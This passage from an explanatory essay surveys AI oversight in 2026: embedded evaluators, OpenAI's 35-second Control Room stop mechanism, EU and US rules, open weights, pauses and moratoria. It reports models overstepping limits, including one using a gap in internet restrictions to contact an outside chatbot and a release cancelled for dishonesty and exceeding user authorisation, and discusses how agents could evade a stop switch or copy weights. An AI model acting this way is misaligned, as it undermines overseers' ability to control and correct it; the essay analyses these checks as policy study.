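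Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic calls the comparison imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority that can punish the bank, whereas METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't order it to stop training a model.

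OpenAI's programme, announced in November, is narrower, with four organisations each examining particular questions. One, Apollo Research, is testing whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen access over time.

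Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI confirms it in writing or Apollo can establish it independently. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Readers would know that something was missing but not what it was. This is still better than no evaluation, but it gives OpenAI the most control over the evidence that outsiders would find hardest to get another way, such as an engineer's worry about a shortcut.

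### Stopping a system in 35 seconds

Evaluators are of little use if nobody can act on their findings. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, which can halt a model's output in the company's research systems within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job.

Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how Control Room can stop a research job. Every job has an identification number, which it sends to the software running a model whenever it needs output. The software then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a researcher or a monitoring system cancels the number, the model stops producing output for that job. The 35-second delay occurs because the software stores permissions for a short time instead of checking each one afresh. If Control Room breaks down, every request is refused.

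This design is sensible because stopping a job does not depend on the job's own code, which an agent might have changed. It also blocks everything during a breakdown, so an agent can't get free by crashing the switch. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a model monitoring another model in training noticed that it had used a gap in the internet restrictions to contact an outside chatbot in September.

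The 35 seconds start only when a person or monitoring program decides to stop the job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent tests of the system and no figures on how often it has used it. A project with 10,000 agents could do up to 97 agent-hours of work in 35 seconds, which might be harmless in mathematics but not in a cyberattack. The switch works only on models that OpenAI is running, so if an agent had copied a model's weights to somebody else's computers, Control Room could not stop the copy.

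An off-switch is also of little use if people can't manage without the system, like the city council without finance staff. Officials might hesitate to halt a system that ran a country's hospitals, because patients could die. Hospitals could keep the switch usable by regularly practising how to work without the system, much as they test their emergency generators.

### Who may order a stop

OpenAI decides when to use Control Room. The law determines whether anyone else can stop or remove an AI system, and the rules of 2026 give outsiders only limited powers.

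The European Union has the strongest regulatory powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission could remove a dangerous model from sale in Europe, but the company might go on running it in California. Some lawyers also argue that the law exempts research. If they are right, the Commission could not regulate the kind of test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

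Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company agrees to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board make sure problems get fixed. The accord creates no government auditor or common testing method. Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

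The board committee is the most promising part, since a board can overrule a chief executive. But its members answer to the company, and a company losing customers to a rival will find it hard to halt its best product. The Indian Express reports that US senators are considering proposals that would let courts block the release of models that pose unacceptable risks. That would move the decision outside the company, though judges would need expert help to make it well. Blocking a release would also come too late to prevent any harm the model did during training.

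No government can order a stop to AI in another country. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in November 2026. Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). After an earlier summit in September, the US had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. The channel could keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it gives neither any means of switching off the other's systems.

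### Spreading access or restricting it

Once a developer has published a model's weights, no law or switch can recall them, because anyone who has downloaded them can run the model. Some people see this as a danger, and others see it as a protection against concentrated power.

Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes the dispute as it stood in July 2026. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that giving everyone a "personal superintelligence" would protect people from a future controlled by a few companies and governments. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that open models help people defend computer systems. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on the chips that help China build powerful open models, but he did not ask for a ban on such models. All three run companies that would gain from the policies they favour. Nvidia sells more chips if more people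 run their own models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

Spreading access works as a check only if it makes people more equal. Few people can afford to run 10,000 copies of a model at once, so Zuckerberg's proposal would also have to spread computing power. Defence would also have to keep up with attack. If a thousand people each use the same model to look for flaws in a bank's software, the bank has to fix every flaw, because an attacker needs only one.

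Restricting access to AI models limits how many people get dangerous abilities, but it leaves the companies that hold the models with more power over everyone else. It also fails if someone else publishes an equally good model. In July a Chinese company released Kimi K3 with open weights, which gave anyone access to abilities close to those of the best American models.

A middle course would set access according to what a model can do. A model that can teach mathematics could be open to everyone, while one that can break into a power grid would be available only to people who defend such systems. This is hard to enforce when a model's weights are published, because users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. It is easier when a company runs the model and can monitor what customers do with it, but that company then becomes another power to keep in check.

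### Slowing down

Checks take time to build, and several companies have now slowed down to build them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped part of its training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It paused again in September after the model contacted the outside chatbot. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on honesty tests and was more likely to go beyond what users had authorised.

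These decisions show that a company can hold back a valuable product during a race. But the pauses lasted days or weeks, and a company can pause safely only until its rivals catch up. A company with a three-month lead has about three months if its rivals continue at full speed.

Many in the AI industry want an outside body to make everyone slow down. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition. "Pacing the Frontier" asks the US government to help create international tools for slowing AI development if it starts to escape human control. In September, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman agreed, and wants governments to make such decisions through democratic processes.

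Zuckerberg replied that companies already have good reasons to make their systems safe, and pointed out that Meta had delayed an agent of its own without asking rivals to do the same. But his argument covers only harm that the company itself would suffer. A company that builds a slightly dangerous system keeps the profits if all goes well, while everyone shares the harm if it doesn't. Others suspect the leading companies of wanting rules that would keep smaller competitors out. That suspicion is reasonable, but it is a stronger argument against letting those companies write the rules than against slowing down.

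Slowing AI development helps only if people use the extra time well. A one-year delay would help a great deal if companies learned to check a model's honesty reliably in that time. If they instead bought more chips and waited for the rules to lapse, the delay could make things worse, because their models might then improve in one sudden jump, the kind of change that makes bargaining between rivals hardest.

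### Not building it at all

Some people think that none of these checks would hold against a superintelligence, so nobody should build one. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that regulation is not enough and called for "an immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier AI development". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for international action to prevent uncontrolled development of superintelligence, which Rost says more than 133,000 people have signed. A ban would avoid the problem that defeats most of Rost's tests, because people would only have to control other people and companies, which they know how to do.

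The usual objection to a ban is that it must hold everywhere. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Past bans give this worry some support. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspections that might have exposed the programme.

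A ban on superintelligence would be easier to inspect than a ban on biological weapons in one respect. Training the strongest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. These are much harder to hide than a laboratory growing anthrax. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so inspectors would have to look for smaller data centres each year.

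Bessent's reply is also too strong if the aim is to delay superintelligence rather than prevent it forever. If the United States and China both stopped, the countries behind them would need time to catch up, and most of those countries depend on chips that the United States, China or their trading partners could refuse to sell. The hard part is getting both to stop, because each would want proof that the other had stopped.

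Leaders would be more tempted to break a ban on superintelligence if they expected to control the one they built, since secretly building it could then bring them enormous power. *Control Inversion* argues that even the owner would lose control. Leaders who accept that argument would have much less reason to cheat, because their government would be endangering itself along with everyone else.
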